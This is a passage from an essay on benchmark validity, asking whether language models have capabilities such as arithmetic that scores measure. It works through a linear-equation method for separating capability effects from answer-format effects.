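### Do models have capabilities to change?

The difficulty of finding capabilities inside models supports an objection to test realism. Under test realism, a benchmark can measure reasoning only if reasoning exists as an attribute of the model. Freiesleben argues that realists have not shown that it does. Human reasoning is at least plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms, but it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond producing answers that resemble human reasoning. Inferring the attribute from those answers requires particularly strong evidence, which Freiesleben thinks realists must provide.

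Realists could point to mechanisms that researchers have already found inside models. Freiesleben replies that these mostly concern narrow matters, such as addition, the Golden Gate Bridge or the location of Paris, and that supporting realism about reasoning would require equally robust links between internal structures and much broader patterns of behaviour.

This seems right for reasoning, but less damaging for arithmetic. Even for arithmetic, the carry result is a warning that a match with a schoolbook algorithm can be spurious. But something in Llama's weights must produce the correct answers, so the result doesn't rule out a mechanism for addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama also uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Realists need this kind of evidence, that a model reuses one mechanism across different tasks.

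A stricter realist could accept that models have no capabilities in the relevant sense and that benchmarks therefore don't measure any. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. But the realist may lose less in practice than this suggests, since they could still use a score to predict performance on similar items while denying that it measures a capability.

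The remaining option Freiesleben considers is to identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But different behaviours generally don't cause one another. A model's success on reasoning problems may accompany its success on questions about other people's beliefs, but it doesn't produce that success. Without a cause, this version of realism becomes hard to distinguish from Cronbach and Meehl's network account.

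Harding and Sharadin's dispositional account offers a way around this dilemma, because it doesn't identify a capability with a single internal component or with any particular performance. Temperature isn't located in any one molecule, but it exists and affects thermometers. An ability could likewise depend on many weights and still affect a score.

The claim that a model's arithmetic capability explains its benchmark score would be true by definition if "arithmetic capability" only meant "would do well on this benchmark". For the claim to be informative, the capability has to cover much more than the benchmark, including other numbers, wordings and response formats.

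The effect of a capability should also depend little on how the model acquired it. Two gases at the same temperature have the same effect on a thermometer, whatever heated them. Suppose that three training methods each raise a model's success on a broad set of new arithmetic problems from 60% to 75%, without changing how the capability is expressed. If each method adds about 12 points to the benchmark score, it makes sense to treat arithmetic capability as one quantity that affects the score. If they add 3, 12 and 20 points, "arithmetic capability" probably covers several abilities with different effects.

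### Estimating effects without a clean change

Realistic training methods would probably change the format of a model's answers as well as its capability. Researchers can still estimate the effect of the capability if they have two manipulations that change capability and format in different proportions. They don't need to locate capability or format inside the network.

Suppose that researchers measure arithmetic capability and answer format with separate tests, each in points, and find these changes:

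| | Capability | Format | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on worked problems | +10 | +1 | +8.5 |
| Training on answer layout | +2 | +8 | +5.6 |

Let a be the effect on the score of one point of capability, and b the effect of one point of format. If the effects simply add up,

10a + b = 8.5

2a + 8b = 5.6

Multiplying the first equation by 8 gives 80a + 8b = 68. Subtracting the second leaves 78a = 62.4, so a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. Both manipulations were fat-handed, meaning each changed more than one variable, but together they indicate that a 10-point gain in capability alone would raise the score by 8 points.

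Two equations with two unknowns have exactly one solution unless they conflict or repeat each other, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumptions are correct. A third manipulation can test them. If it raises both capability and format by 5 points, the score should rise by 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 points. A rise of 9 would suggest that something else changed, such as how often the model refuses. Researchers could then measure refusals and add them to the equations, but they would need at least three manipulations to estimate the three effects and a fourth to check them.

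The method fails when the two manipulations have proportional effects. Suppose the first raises capability by 10, format by 1 and the score by 8.5, and the second raises each by half as much. The second equation then adds no information. Weights of 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for format fit both equations, but so do 0.85 and 0, which would mean that format has no effect on the score.

Nearly proportional effects are almost as bad, because small measurement errors then cause large errors in the estimates. If the second manipulation raises capability by 5 and format by 0.6, the true rise in score is 4.3 points. Measuring it as 4.5 changes the estimate of a from 0.8 to 0.6 and the estimate of b from 0.5 to 2.5. With the manipulations in the table, an error of the same size, measuring 5.8 instead of 5.6, leaves a at 0.80 and raises b only to 0.53. Manipulations with very different side effects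 are therefore worth looking for, even if none is clean.

The effects also may not be additive. If the score is c × m, as in the earlier examples, improving expression makes each gain in capability raise the score by more. Suppose that c and m both start at 0.50. One manipulation raises them to 0.70 and 0.60, and the score rises from 25% to 42%. Another raises them to 0.60 and 0.90, and the score rises to 54%. Solving the linear equations gives effects of about 0.56 per unit of capability and 0.59 per unit of expression. The true effect of changing either one alone, starting from the original model, is 0.50 per unit. Smaller changes would reduce this error. If the score really is a product, taking logarithms would remove it, because log(c × m) = log c + log m.

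Errors in measuring capability can distort the estimated effect of format. A capability test that records only half of every improvement would double the estimate of a to 1.6, but researchers would still correctly conclude that capability affects the score. Suppose instead that the test records capability gains in full but also adds half of any format change. It would then report gains of 10.5 and 6 instead of 10 and 2. The estimate of a would stay at 0.8, but the estimate of b would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

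The estimate for capability is wrong when capability affects the format test score. If that test uses hard sums, better arithmetic may make the model's answers look tidier. Suppose half of any gain in capability also appears as a gain in format, so the measured format gains are 6 and 9 instead of 1 and 8. Then b stays at 0.5, but a falls from 0.8 to 0.55. To estimate the effect of arithmetic, researchers therefore need a format test that better arithmetic can't affect, such as one based on sums that every version of the model already gets right.
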